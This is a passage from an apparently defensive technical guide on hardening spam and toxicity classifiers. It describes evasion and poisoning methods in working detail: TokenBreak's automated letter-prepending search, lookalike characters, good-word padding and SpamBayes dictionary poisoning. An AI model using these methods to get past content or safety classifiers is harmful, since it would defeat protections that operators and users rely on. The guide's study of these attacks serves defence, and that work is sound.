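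People can also read text that OCR can't. *ArmorOCR* (2026) includes tiny, rotated, mirrored, handwritten and low-contrast text in its collection of difficult images. A sender could write the pitch in pale grey letters that a person can just make out. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) reports that image changes too small for people to notice can also make OCR return the wrong words, and that existing defences often need a lot of computation and reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) needs no access to the model's internals but sees the text it returns. A spammer normally sees at most whether the message arrived, so would need a transfer attack.

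Given the cost, a mail filter can reserve OCR for messages that consist mostly of images, or whose raw and cleaned texts differ widely.

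## Choosing how the model splits and encodes text

Cleaning misses some altered words, and the amount they lower the score depends on how the tokeniser splits them. Choosing a neural classifier usually means choosing its tokeniser too, because each family of models comes with its own. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses byte pair encoding (BPE), and XLM-RoBERTa and recent versions of DeBERTa use Unigram. All three methods produce subword tokens, but they can split the same misspelling differently.

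### How one extra letter breaks a word

BPE starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in its training text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It splits new text by applying the same merges in the order it learned them. Suppose it learned a+m, o+r, a+g, ag+e, m+or, mor+t, mort+g and mortg+age, in that order. These merges turn "mortgage" into one token. In "amortgage", the first merge joins the "a" to the "m", so no "m" is left to join "or". The last four merges never happen, and the word becomes "am", "or", "t", "g" and "age".

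Common implementations of BPE apply the highest-priority merge wherever it occurs in the text (Berglund, 2023, *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*), although some accounts describe BPE as working from left to right. The extra letter therefore disrupts the split by making a high-priority merge possible, and a letter at the end of a word can do the same.

WordPiece builds its vocabulary in a similar way, but according to *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024), it chooses pairs by mutual information, which measures how much more often two pieces occur together than chance would predict. To split a word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then does the same with the remainder, marking every piece after the first with ##. If the longest match for "amortgage" is "am", the rest might become "##ort" and "##gage".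 Even if WordPiece took only the "a", it would need a separate entry for "##mortgage" to keep "mortgage" whole.

Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a very large vocabulary and removing the least useful tokens. Each remaining token has a probability, and the tokeniser chooses the split whose probabilities have the highest product. If "a" has a probability of 1 in 100 and "mortgage" 1 in 100,000, splitting "amortgage" into those two gives 1 in 10 million. Splitting it into "am" (1 in 1,000), "ort" (1 in 10,000) and "gage" (1 in 100,000) gives 1 in a trillion, so the tokeniser keeps "mortgage" whole.

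| Tokeniser | "mortgage" | "amortgage" |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | mortgage | am, or, t, g, age |
| WordPiece | mortgage | am, ##ort, ##gage |
| Unigram | mortgage | a, mortgage |

If the invented filter used BPE or WordPiece and gave the fragments no weight, "Cheap amortgage now" would score 1.0 and pass. With Unigram it would still score 2.5. Real tokenisers show the same pattern. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) put an "f" in front of "instructions". BPE split "finstructions" into "fin", "struct" and "ions", and WordPiece split it into "fins", "truct" and "ions", but Unigram kept "instruction" whole.

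Some of the fragments are also rare in ordinary text. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of an extra "s" in "assembly", which can leave the token "sembly". If such a token rarely appeared in training, the model has had little chance to learn a useful vector for it.

Unigram can keep "mortgage" whole only if the letters are still together and in order, so it can't do this for "morrtgage" or "m0rtgage". It also marks the start of each word, so "mortgage" after a stray letter is a different vocabulary entry from "mortgage" after a space. The classifier will recognise both only if it has learned similar vectors for them.

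### TokenBreak and what it proves

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) automated the extra-letter attack. Its program runs the classifier on each word separately. If the classifier labels a word harmful, or is less than 99.5% confident in its label, the program tries capital and lower-case letters in front of the word. It keeps the first letter that makes the classifier at least 99.5% confident that the word is harmless, then tests the whole message. One message that got past a BPE spam model contained the phrase "an important customer service aannouncement", which few readers would struggle to understand.

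The researchers tested 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 toxic comments on three models each. The last column gives the success rate after they added a defence.

| Task | Model and tokeniser | Detected before attack | Attack success | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | BERT, WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Spam | RoBERTa, BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| Spam | XLM-RoBERTa, Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | not needed |
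| Toxicity | DistilBERT, WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 22.93% |
| Toxicity | RoBERTa, BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| Toxicity | DeBERTa, Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | not needed |

The defence is for operators who can't replace their classifier. A Unigram tokeniser splits the message first, and a program looks up each piece in the classifier's vocabulary. If a piece isn't there, the classifier's tokeniser splits it further. "Amortgage" would reach a WordPiece model as "a" and "mortgage". The defence reduced the number of successful spam messages from 783 to 295 with WordPiece, but only from 42 to 40 with BPE.

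Schulz and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful messages, so its effect on false positives is unknown. The classifier was trained on text split by its own tokeniser, and the defence may split some legitimate words in unfamiliar ways. Operators should test the defence on ordinary mail before using it.

The researchers conclude that the model family determines vulnerability, and they recommend choosing a model that uses Unigram. Their employer, HiddenLayer, sells a tool that identifies a model's family. The evidence doesn't fully support the recommendation, because each task had only one model per tokeniser. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa also differ in their training text, and the people who turned them into spam filters may have used different messages. Such differences seem to matter, since the attack succeeded about six times as often against the BPE model for toxicity as against the one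 for spam.

The zeros could also come from the search. If a classifier is rarely 99.5% confident about a single word, the program finds no acceptable letter and leaves the message unchanged, whatever the tokeniser. The program also adds letters only at the front, where Unigram has its advantage. Schulz and colleagues mention an earlier attack aimed at Unigram models, though they say its output is often hard for the intended target to understand. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) reports a backdoor attack that works with all three tokenisers, but the attacker must tamper with the model before the operator uses it.

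Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *TokSuite* by changing only the tokeniser. They trained 14 language models with the same design, the same sources of training text and matching starting values, then asked them simple multiple-choice questions with and without typos, lookalike letters, spacing mistakes and scanning errors. On the altered English questions, the model with XGLM's Unigram tokeniser lost 12% of its accuracy, compared with 14% for GPT-2's BPE tokeniser and 18% for multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokeniser.

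The order is the same as in TokenBreak, but the gaps are far smaller, and models with other BPE tokenisers lost 11% to 19%. Nobody searched for the most damaging letter in this test, so the results don't rule out a large difference under attack. They suggest that the tokeniser's type alone is a poor guide to robustness. Preprocessing made a much bigger difference in one category, questions containing decorative Unicode letters. XGLM's model lost 11% there and the others lost 51% to 61%, because XGLM's tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation first.

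Other tests suggest that Unigram's advantage disappears when letters change inside a word. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. The difference was largest for SentencePiece, a tokenising program that uses Unigram by default, and smallest for BPE. An operator comparing two classifiers should therefore test them by adding, replacing and removing letters at the start, middle and end of words, and should not reject a BPE model because of TokenBreak alone.

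### RETVec

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the vocabulary. The program, developed at Google, turns each word into a list of numbers calculated from its characters, and similar spellings get similar lists.

The character encoder takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, giving a list of 384 ones and zeros. Without leading zeros, the letter "o" is 1101111 and the digit "0" is 0110000. These differ in six places, so "mortgage" and "m0rtgage" match in 378 of their 384 positions. A subword tokeniser might give the two words no tokens in common.

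This encoding is less robust to an added letter, because the "a" in "amortgage" moves every later letter along by one position and so changes much of the list. A neural network with 230,000 parameters therefore converts the 384 numbers into a vector of 256 numbers. The smaller BPE and SentencePiece models in the same experiments needed about 8 million parameters just to store their token vectors.

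The network learned from 88.8 million words in 157 languages, plus 8.9 million random strings. Bursztein and colleagues made 20 versions of each, 16 with up to four alterations. The alterations included missing and repeated letters, swaps, punctuation, emoji and homoglyphs. Every training batch contained two versions of the same word, and training moved their vectors closer together while pushing the vectors of different words apart. "Mortgage", "m0rtgage" and "amortgage" should then have similar vectors even if the classifier has only seen the first. The classifier reads these vectors in place of token vectors and is otherwise trained as usual.

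To test the idea, the researchers trained the same small BERT model on news topics with different encoders. They attacked each version with TextBugger, DeepWordBug and the misspelling search by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| BPE | 90.8% | 67.8% |
| Whole words | 89.4% | 63.9% |
| RETVec, character encoder only | 93.0% | 45.6% |
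| RETVec, complete | 93.7% | 44.8% |

The complete version of RETVec reduced the average attack success rate by at least 23 percentage points compared with the two subword tokenisers, and by 19 points compared with whole words, without lowering accuracy on unaltered text. But the average includes Pruthi and colleagues' mild attack, which succeeded only 9.7% of the time. TextBugger still succeeded on 67.9% of the texts, so RETVec is far from a complete defence against a sender who can query the classifier.

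In this test, the character encoder did almost as well without the small network, but the network helped more against random typos. When every word in the news texts contained a typo, average accuracy across three types of classifier was 81.2% with the network, 68.5% without it and 51.5% with SentencePiece.

RETVec also works on one word at a time. If a sender writes "m o r t g a g e", RETVec produces eight vectors for single letters, and the classifier has to put the word back together. RETVec also encodes only the first 16 characters of each word. With two zero-width characters between adjacent letters, "mortgage" has 22 characters, and its last two letters fall outside the limit. Removing the zero-width characters first would close this gap with little extra work.

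### What the Gmail figures mean

Google announced in November 2023 that it had added RETVec to Gmail's spam classifier. It reported that the spam detection rate improved by 38%, the false positive rate fell by 19.4%, and the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI processors, fell by 83%.

The 38% almost certainly refers to the spam that Gmail's old classifier missed. A 38% increase in the detection rate itself would put it above 100% if the classifier had already caught more than about 72% of spam. The research paper reports that, with false positives held at 0.80%, replacing SentencePiece with RETVec raised the share of spam detected by about 0.51%, which meant catching 38% of the spam that the old version would have missed. These figures imply that detection rose from roughly 98.7% to 99.2%. For a service of Gmail's size, that increase is still a large number of messages.

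The paper held false positives constant, so the 19.4% reduction must come from a different comparison, which Google didn't describe. The announcement also says RETVec allowed a smaller main model, so the 83% saving doesn't come from the encoder alone.

Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison because the test mail is private. Google didn't report how many of the newly caught messages contained altered spellings, so some of the gain may have come from better handling of other languages, which RETVec also improved in the public tests. Google also didn't report how detection changed after spammers had time to adjust. It doesn't appear to have published newer figures for RETVec in Gmail, so these describe the filter as it was in 2023.

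### Reading characters, bytes or pictures

A classifier can also read single characters and learn how they form words. Adding or removing spaces can make most words unrecognisable to a classifier that reads whole words, but Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, expected this to hardly affect character-level models. Tao and colleagues gave a character-level model called CANINE and three subword models the same final training. They then replaced a tenth of the characters at random and had each model judge how similar pairs of sentences were. CANINE kept 70% of its original performance, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%.

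Byte-level models read the bytes a computer uses to store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. One such model, ByT5, has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens and can represent any character. In the *TokSuite* experiment, the model with ByT5's tokeniser lost 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar mistakes, the smallest loss among the 14 models. Reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness, though. On the broader set of English typos and lookalikes, the same model lost 14%, as much as the model with GPT-2's tokeniser.

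Both methods produce much longer inputs. "Cheap mortgage now" might be three subword tokens, but it is 18 characters or bytes. Across the five languages in Altıntaş and colleagues' training text, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes with ByT5's tokeniser and 471 gigabytes with Google's Gemma-2 tokeniser. A Transformer's computation grows faster than its input length, and a fixed input limit covers less of the message. A classifier limited to 512 bytes reads only about 85 English words, which makes it easier for a sender to push the pitch past the limit.

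*Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021) introduces a model that shortens its input internally. At each position, the model forms blocks of one to four bytes, scores them, and blends their vectors in proportion to the scores. It then averages neighbouring positions to shorten the sequence. Because the scores are part of the network, training can adjust how the model groups bytes for a particular task. On two collections of toxic comments, character-level models including Charformer did better than a subword model.

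Google's Jigsaw unit adopted this design for Perspective, the toxicity service that dots and doubled letters had fooled in 2017. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe the new model in *A New Generation of Perspective API* and test it on disguised spellings. They replaced between zero and 50% of the letters in English comments with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model got worse as the share of replaced letters rose, but the new one outperformed Perspective's previous model and two multilingual subword models at every level above zero. The substitutions were random, so the test doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who searches for substitutions that fool it.

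The model also covered more languages. Lees and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Averaged over 12 languages, the new model did so 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a BERT model trained on similar comments. In English, the BERT model was slightly better, at 98.2% compared with 97.7%. The new model also had trouble separating harmless sentences that contained Japanese and Korean words for "homosexual" from toxic ones. An operator therefore has to test each language separately, even if the model can encode all of them.

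Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. English stayed on the old model at first, so the English test of Perspective that Le and colleagues published in 2022 may not have measured the new one. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Operators who still depend on Perspective should use it to score a fixed set of ordinary and altered comments before then, so that they can compare its scores with its replacement's on the same comments.

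A visual encoder draws the text as an image, cuts the image into small patches and feeds those to the classifier without converting them back into letters, as OCR would. A Cyrillic "а" or a zero-width character should change the input little, as with OCR, but the classifier itself has to learn that "morrtgage" means "mortgage". Drawing every message also takes a lot of computation.

Switching to any of these encoders requires retraining the classifier, because its weights fit the old tokens. An operator whose subword classifier performs well should first improve the cleaning step and repeat the attacks. If letter changes still get through, RETVec is the replacement that takes the fewest resources to try, while a byte-level model makes the most sense for short comments in many languages.

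| Encoder | Robustness to altered spellings | Cost | Language coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | weakest against an added first letter in TokenBreak | low | depends on the vocabulary |
| BPE | varied widely between models | low | any character if it works on bytes, but fragments unfamiliar languages |
| Unigram | resisted added first letters; no clear advantage against changes inside words | low | depends on the vocabulary |
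| RETVec | better than subwords, but TextBugger still succeeded on two-thirds of texts | very low | trained on 157 languages |
| Characters | better than subwords against random changes | high, because inputs are long | any script |
| Bytes | best in Perspective's test, about average in *TokSuite*'s English typo test | high, though Charformer reduces it | any script, with longer inputs for non-Latin ones |
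| Visual | should resist lookalikes and invisible characters, less so misspellings | high, because it draws every message | any script its fonts can display |

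## Training the filter to resist altered messages

Cleaning the text doesn't help against good words added in plain view. An operator can instead change what the classifier learns, most simply by labeling messages that got past the filter as spam and adding them to its training data. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered almost completely this way. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge saw a similar effect with logistic regression in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008). When they added 500 good words to each of half the spam messages in the test set, the classifier caught 57% of all the test spam. It caught roughly 75% after they also added 10 good words to each of half the spam messages in the training set.

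When the training spam was padded with 30 or more good words, meaning words typical of legitimate mail, adding such words to a test message made the filter more likely to block it. The words had become evidence of spam, as in the test by Stern and colleagues. However, the training and test words came from the same list of 1,000, and Jorgensen and colleagues warn that retraining helps only if the same good words recur.

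### Poisoning through retraining

An attacker can cause this damage on purpose, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed on SpamBayes in 2008. They assumed that the operator regularly retrains the filter on all incoming mail, including the attacker's spam. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. When these emails made up about 1% of the 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

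A small number of attack emails can corrupt a filter because the weights of rare words change easily. Suppose a naive Bayes filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "Oregon" appears in 18 of the spam and 50 of the ham. Its weight is ln(0.0036 / 0.01), or −1.0, where a negative weight indicates ham. After 100 attack emails, the word appears in 118 of 5,100 spam messages, and its weight rises to +0.8. A word found in 18% of spam and half of all ham also starts at −1.0, but the same number of attack emails raises it only to −0.9. The attack therefore does most damage to names and specialist terms, which are often the best evidence that a message is legitimate.

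The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker sends. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Limiting how many different words one training message can contribute would stop this crude version of the attack, though an attacker could spread the words over more emails.

A focused attack needs fewer words because the attacker wants to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include. In tests on 20 target emails, 300 attack emails changed the classification of 60% of the targets when the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in each target.

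Reject On Negative Impact, one of two defences Nelson and colleagues tried, trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it causes too many errors on known mail. It caught every dictionary email in a small test and discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet.

The second defence resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining, using messages held back from training. During the dictionary attack, this kept all legitimate mail out of the spam category. But even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it by hand.

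### Training against the most damaging change

Retraining on past attacks always leaves the filter one step behind. Adversarial training searches for new attacks on the classifier while it is still learning. Its goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case error:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here x is a training message, y is its correct label, S(x) is the set of altered versions the sender is allowed to make, and L is the classifier's error. Training repeats three steps:

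1. Take a batch of training messages.
2. Search for the allowed change to each message that most increases the current classifier's error.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered messages, keeping their original labels.

Dalvi's game also prepared a filter for the sender's best move, but calculated that move only once, for a known filter. Here the search starts again whenever the weights change. RETVec was instead trained on random alterations. For a mail filter, S(x) should include attacks for spam but only ordinary typing mistakes for ham, since honest senders don't try to get their mail blocked.

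Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, trained BERT this way on short film reviews. Their search, Charmer, finds the 20 positions in a text where a change matters most, then tries every character and a deletion at each. They compared training against Charmer with training against TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens.

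| Training | Accuracy, unaltered text | One-character attack success | Word-replacement attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against character changes | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against token changes | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against character changes raised the share of all reviews classified correctly under a one-character attack from 33% to 69%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered text by five points and did not protect against word replacement. Training against token changes lowered accuracy on unaltered text by more than twice as much and made the model slightly easier to fool with a single character. In the test by Pruthi and colleagues, however, training on altered reviews improved accuracy under a one-letter attack by only about one point.

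A defence can fail almost completely if S(x) leaves out something a sender can do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a defence that gives words with similar spellings the same code. Charmer succeeded less than 1% of the time when it could insert only lower-case English letters and had to follow four other rules, such as leaving each word's first and last letters alone. When they let it insert other characters but kept the four other rules, it succeeded 98% of the time.

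The repeated searches are slow. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that the full Charmer search took 118 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 messages would take almost 13 hours. Trying only one position per step took 15 seconds and gave the trained model the same robustness. A faster method called LEAF took 2 to 3 seconds with similar results, which would shorten the pass to 12 to 21 minutes. Operators can use a faster search for training and keep the full Charmer search for the final test.

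### Judging a message by its parts

Two other defences target added words specifically. Jorgensen and colleagues divided each message into parts and blocked it if any part looked like spam. If pⱼ is the probability that part j is spam, the probability for the whole message is:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the invented filter, "Cheap mortgage now Eugene Oregon" scores 0.5 as a whole and passes. If the filter scores the pitch and the place names separately, the pitch scores 2.5, a spam probability of 92%. No matter how low the place names score, the probability for the whole message can't fall below 92%. This method, called multiple-instance learning, needs training labels only for whole messages and learns which parts account for them.

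The result depends on how the filter divides the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. One cuts the message in half, one sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups, and two compare it with average spam and average ham. They trained each filter on one batch of dated mail, tested it on the next, and set its threshold so that 90% of blocked messages were spam. The table shows how much spam each filter caught before and after they added 500 good words to half of the spam messages.

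| Filter | No padding | Half the spam padded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Parts: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts: groups of words | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half the spam was unaltered, so these figures understate how much padding reduced detection. If ordinary logistic regression caught unaltered spam at the same rate as before, it caught only about 15% of the padded messages, while the filter that grouped words caught about 89%.

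Senders can easily defeat the method of cutting a message in half by scattering good words through the pitch instead of adding them at the end. When the simulated sender did this, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Scattering doesn't affect the grouping method, which ignores word position. But when the sender knew every good word the filter used and added them all to every spam message, the grouping method caught only 74% of spam, and 23% of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all their filters defeated in practice under that attack.

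In another experiment, the filter discarded the neutral and ham-like words. Added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 76% of the spam.

### Weights that cannot go below zero

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) kept all the words but set every negative weight to zero after each training step, so that no word could lower the spam score. Training still uses ham to set how much evidence of spam the filter needs before it blocks a message.

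The proof for a linear filter takes two lines. Let the score be s(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is how often word i occurs and every wᵢ ≥ 0. Adding word j another d times changes the score by

s(x′) − s(x) = wⱼd ≥ 0

so a blocked message stays blocked, whatever the sender adds. With this rule, "Eugene" and "Oregon" have a weight of zero in the invented filter, and the padded message scores 2.5 instead of 0.5.

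The proof assumes that adding one word leaves the values of the others unchanged. This is false if the filter divides word counts by message length, because padding then shrinks the value of "mortgage". It is also false if the filter reads only the start of a message, or uses word pairs that an inserted word can break up. The assumption fails for Transformers too, because added tokens change the vectors of all the other tokens.

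Fleshman and colleagues tested logistic regression filters on two public email collections, TREC 2006 and TREC 2007. An attacker who could read the weights got every spam message past the ordinary filter by adding seven words in the first collection and four in the second. With non-negative weights, adding words did not help the attacker, but the filters did much worse on unaltered mail.

| Collection and weights | Accuracy | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
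|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

If the test mail contained the same share of spam as the full collections, the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate messages in 2006 and 7% in 2007, which few mail services could accept. These errors are predictable because the filters ignore evidence that a message is legitimate. If "meeting" weighs −0.3, the invented filter with ordinary weights gives "Mortgage meeting Eugene" a score of 0.2 and delivers it. With non-negative weights, the filter gives it a score of 1.5 and blocks it. Raising the threshold would deliver more of these messages but also let through more spam.

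The sender can still misspell or replace the bad words. "Cheap m0rtgage now" scores 1.0 with either set of weights and passes, and a message that replaces "mortgage" with a synonym might pass too. Non-negative weights therefore work best after a cleaning step that corrects spelling.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping both versions and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. A mail operator could instead compare the two scores for each message and send it for review when they differ greatly. In the invented filter, the padded pitch would show a gap of 2.0 and the legitimate "Mortgage meeting Eugene" a gap of 1.3, so reviewers would see some legitimate mail too.

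### Guarantees against a fixed number of edits

The non-negative proof covers any number of added words but no other change. Researchers working on certified robustness aim for a broader guarantee, that the filter's verdict on a message will stay the same after any r edits. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one unit of text, such as a character or a word. A wrong verdict can also be guaranteed, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of messages whose verdicts are both correct and guaranteed.

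Checking every altered version is practical only for a single edit. In one collection of news texts, one character edit could produce up to 85,686 versions of a text, and two could produce billions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids this by calculating a limit on how much one character edit can change the score. If a message scores g above the threshold and one edit can change the score by at most G, the verdict is safe for g/G edits, rounded down. For example, if G is 0.6, a message 1.5 above the threshold is safe for two edits. The invented filter can't guarantee even one edit to "Cheap mortgage now", because "m0rtgage" removes the whole margin of 1.5.

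For a neural network, the method calculates a limit for each layer and multiplies the limits together. The total is accurate only if every layer amplifies the edit as much as it can, which seldom happens with real edits. The researchers therefore scaled each layer during training to keep the total limit at 1. This restricts what the network can learn. On short reviews of films, the restricted networks were 63% to 67% accurate, compared with 86% to 89% for the same design without the restriction.

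The guarantees were still weak. The table shows the results for news topics from the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered text.

| Edits | Correct after the strongest attack tried | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | n/a |
| One character | 62.2% | 38.8% |
| Two characters | 46.5% | 13.9% |

Checking every one-edit version showed that 62.1% of the texts were safe. The method missed more than a third of these, but it was about 3,000 times faster. It could guarantee at most 1.8% of the short film reviews against two edits. Short texts were harder to certify, which is a problem for filters that read brief comments.

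The method also applies only to simple convolutional networks that take single characters as input. A subword tokeniser can turn one character edit into several changed tokens, and an ordinary Transformer has no fixed limit on how much a small input change can alter its output.

### Guarantees by majority vote

A second method works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, usually 95%. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) first trains the classifier on messages with most of their words deleted at random, so that it can cope with missing words. To classify a new message, the method deletes each word with a probability of 90%, classifies the remaining fragment and repeats this thousands of times. The most common label becomes the verdict.

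If a sender replaces r words, 0.9ʳ of the fragments contain none of the replacements and keep their label. Suppose the classifier labelled 98% of the original fragments as spam. After five replacements, 59% of the fragments are unchanged, and the labels of the other 41% may change. Even if the classifier labels all of that 41% "ham", at least 57% of the fragments still get the label "spam", and the filter blocks the message. After seven replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, below a majority. The full proof also covers inserted and deleted words.

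The guarantee stays small because, even if every original fragment looks like spam, 0.9ʳ has to exceed one half, so r can't be more than 6. On the SpamAssassin collection, the median guarantee equaled this limit of 6 words, in messages that averaged 228 words. Accuracy on unaltered mail was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for the undefended classifier. Deleting 95% of the words would raise the limit to 13 but leave even less text to classify, and deleting 90% already tends to remove every word of a message as short as "Cheap mortgage now".

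These edits apply to whole words, so changing "mortgage" to "m0rtgage" counts as one edit, no matter how many letters change. Writing "m o r t g a g e" replaces one word with eight, so it counts as eight edits and exceeds the guarantee. Adding seven good words to a message also exceeds it.

The filter may also resist attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. TextFooler reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on SpamAssassin mail from 97.6% to 36.2%, but the defended one's only from 97.2% to 95.5%. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. The defended classifier processes queries more slowly, so the time limit may account for some of the difference.

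*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved the guarantee by deleting a larger share of longer messages. If the filter aims to keep about 22 words, it deletes 90% of a 228-word message and 98% of a 1,000-word one. The average guarantee grew by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 2%. The researchers also report that the number of altered texts covered by the median guarantee increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to about five more word edits, since each extra edit multiplied the number by more than a million in the *CERT-ED* results.

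Both experiments used 1,000 classifier runs to reach each verdict and 4,000 more to calculate the guarantee, far too many for every message at a busy mail service. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of changed words, and a spammer can exceed that limit by rewriting the whole pitch while keeping its meaning. For now, these methods are more useful for testing a sample of mail than for filtering live mail.

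### Learning new evasions without forgetting old ones

Retraining only on the latest evasion can make a classifier worse at detecting earlier ones. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, tested this on toxic comments with nine kinds of change:

- **Changes to letters:** inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping letters, removing letters, substituting lookalikes or digits, and masking letters with asterisks.
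- **Changes to wording:** using abbreviations, surrounding the comment with authoritative text, and surrounding it with distracting words.

A BERT classifier trained on one kind of change usually did well on that kind but often did no better than guessing on others. The researchers then trained classifiers on the nine kinds in turn, in four different orders, and measured their average accuracy at the end.

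| Training method | Accuracy after all nine |
|---|---|
| Each kind in turn, with no protection against forgetting | 78.3% |
| Best existing method for learning in stages | 81.0% |
| ContiGuard without its language model | 82.0% |
| All nine kinds together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

In ContiGuard, a language model suggests what the altered comment means and lists signs of toxicity, and the classifier uses this information along with the comment. Training also suppresses features that push the score towards both labels, since they don't help tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Finally, the system keeps a few examples of each earlier kind of alteration and trains the classifier to represent them much as it did before.

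The language model contributed most. Removing it lowered the score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the stored examples and 0.8 for the training on useful features. The full system scored only 0.6 points higher than ordinary training on all nine kinds together. An operator who still has the old training messages can therefore get nearly the same result by retraining on everything, without a language model. Stored examples are more useful to an operator who has to delete most old messages for privacy reasons.

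Software generated the nine kinds of changes, so Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, a collection of altered comments written by people. It did better there than on the software-generated changes and beat the previous best result on NoisyHate, which was 67.2%. A version that used the language model only during training also performed well on NoisyHate and processed about 220 comments a second.

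## Using a large language model as the filter

ContiGuard uses a language model to advise a trained classifier, but an operator can also let the language model make the decision itself. A large language model is trained on a large body of writing to predict text, and it can answer written questions, such as whether an email is spam.

The quickest way to use a large language model as a filter is to write a prompt. The Stalwart mail server's *LLM Classifier* sends the model each email's subject and body, and with the default prompt the model classifies the email as unsolicited, commercial, harmful or legitimate. The operator needs no labelled mail and can change the policy by editing the prompt.

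Changing a prompt's wording can reduce missed phishing but flag more legitimate mail, much as changing a threshold can. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested several prompts on 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails. When a short prompt asked only for a label, Grok-3 caught 65% of the phishing, and 71% of the emails it flagged were phishing. When the prompt also listed five warning signs, such as urgency and poor grammar, Grok-3 caught 98%, but only 34% of the emails it flagged were phishing. Twenty phishing emails are too few for precise figures, but the change is large enough that operators should retest legitimate mail whenever they edit a prompt.

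The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on labelled messages. Tang and Li gave GPT-2 and BERT a final layer that outputs spam or ham, so the result works like any other neural classifier. Fine-tuning needs labelled mail, but it lets an operator use a much smaller model.

### Why misspellings should matter less

Large language models are trained on text full of typing mistakes, slang and scanning errors, so "m0rtgage" may have appeared in the training data in the same contexts as "mortgage". A model can also use the rest of the sentence to work out the word. According to the research review in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), Transformers such as BERT struggle with corrupted text, while GPT-4 handles it almost as well as people do. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that large models can tolerate badly broken tokens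 and many meaningless characters.

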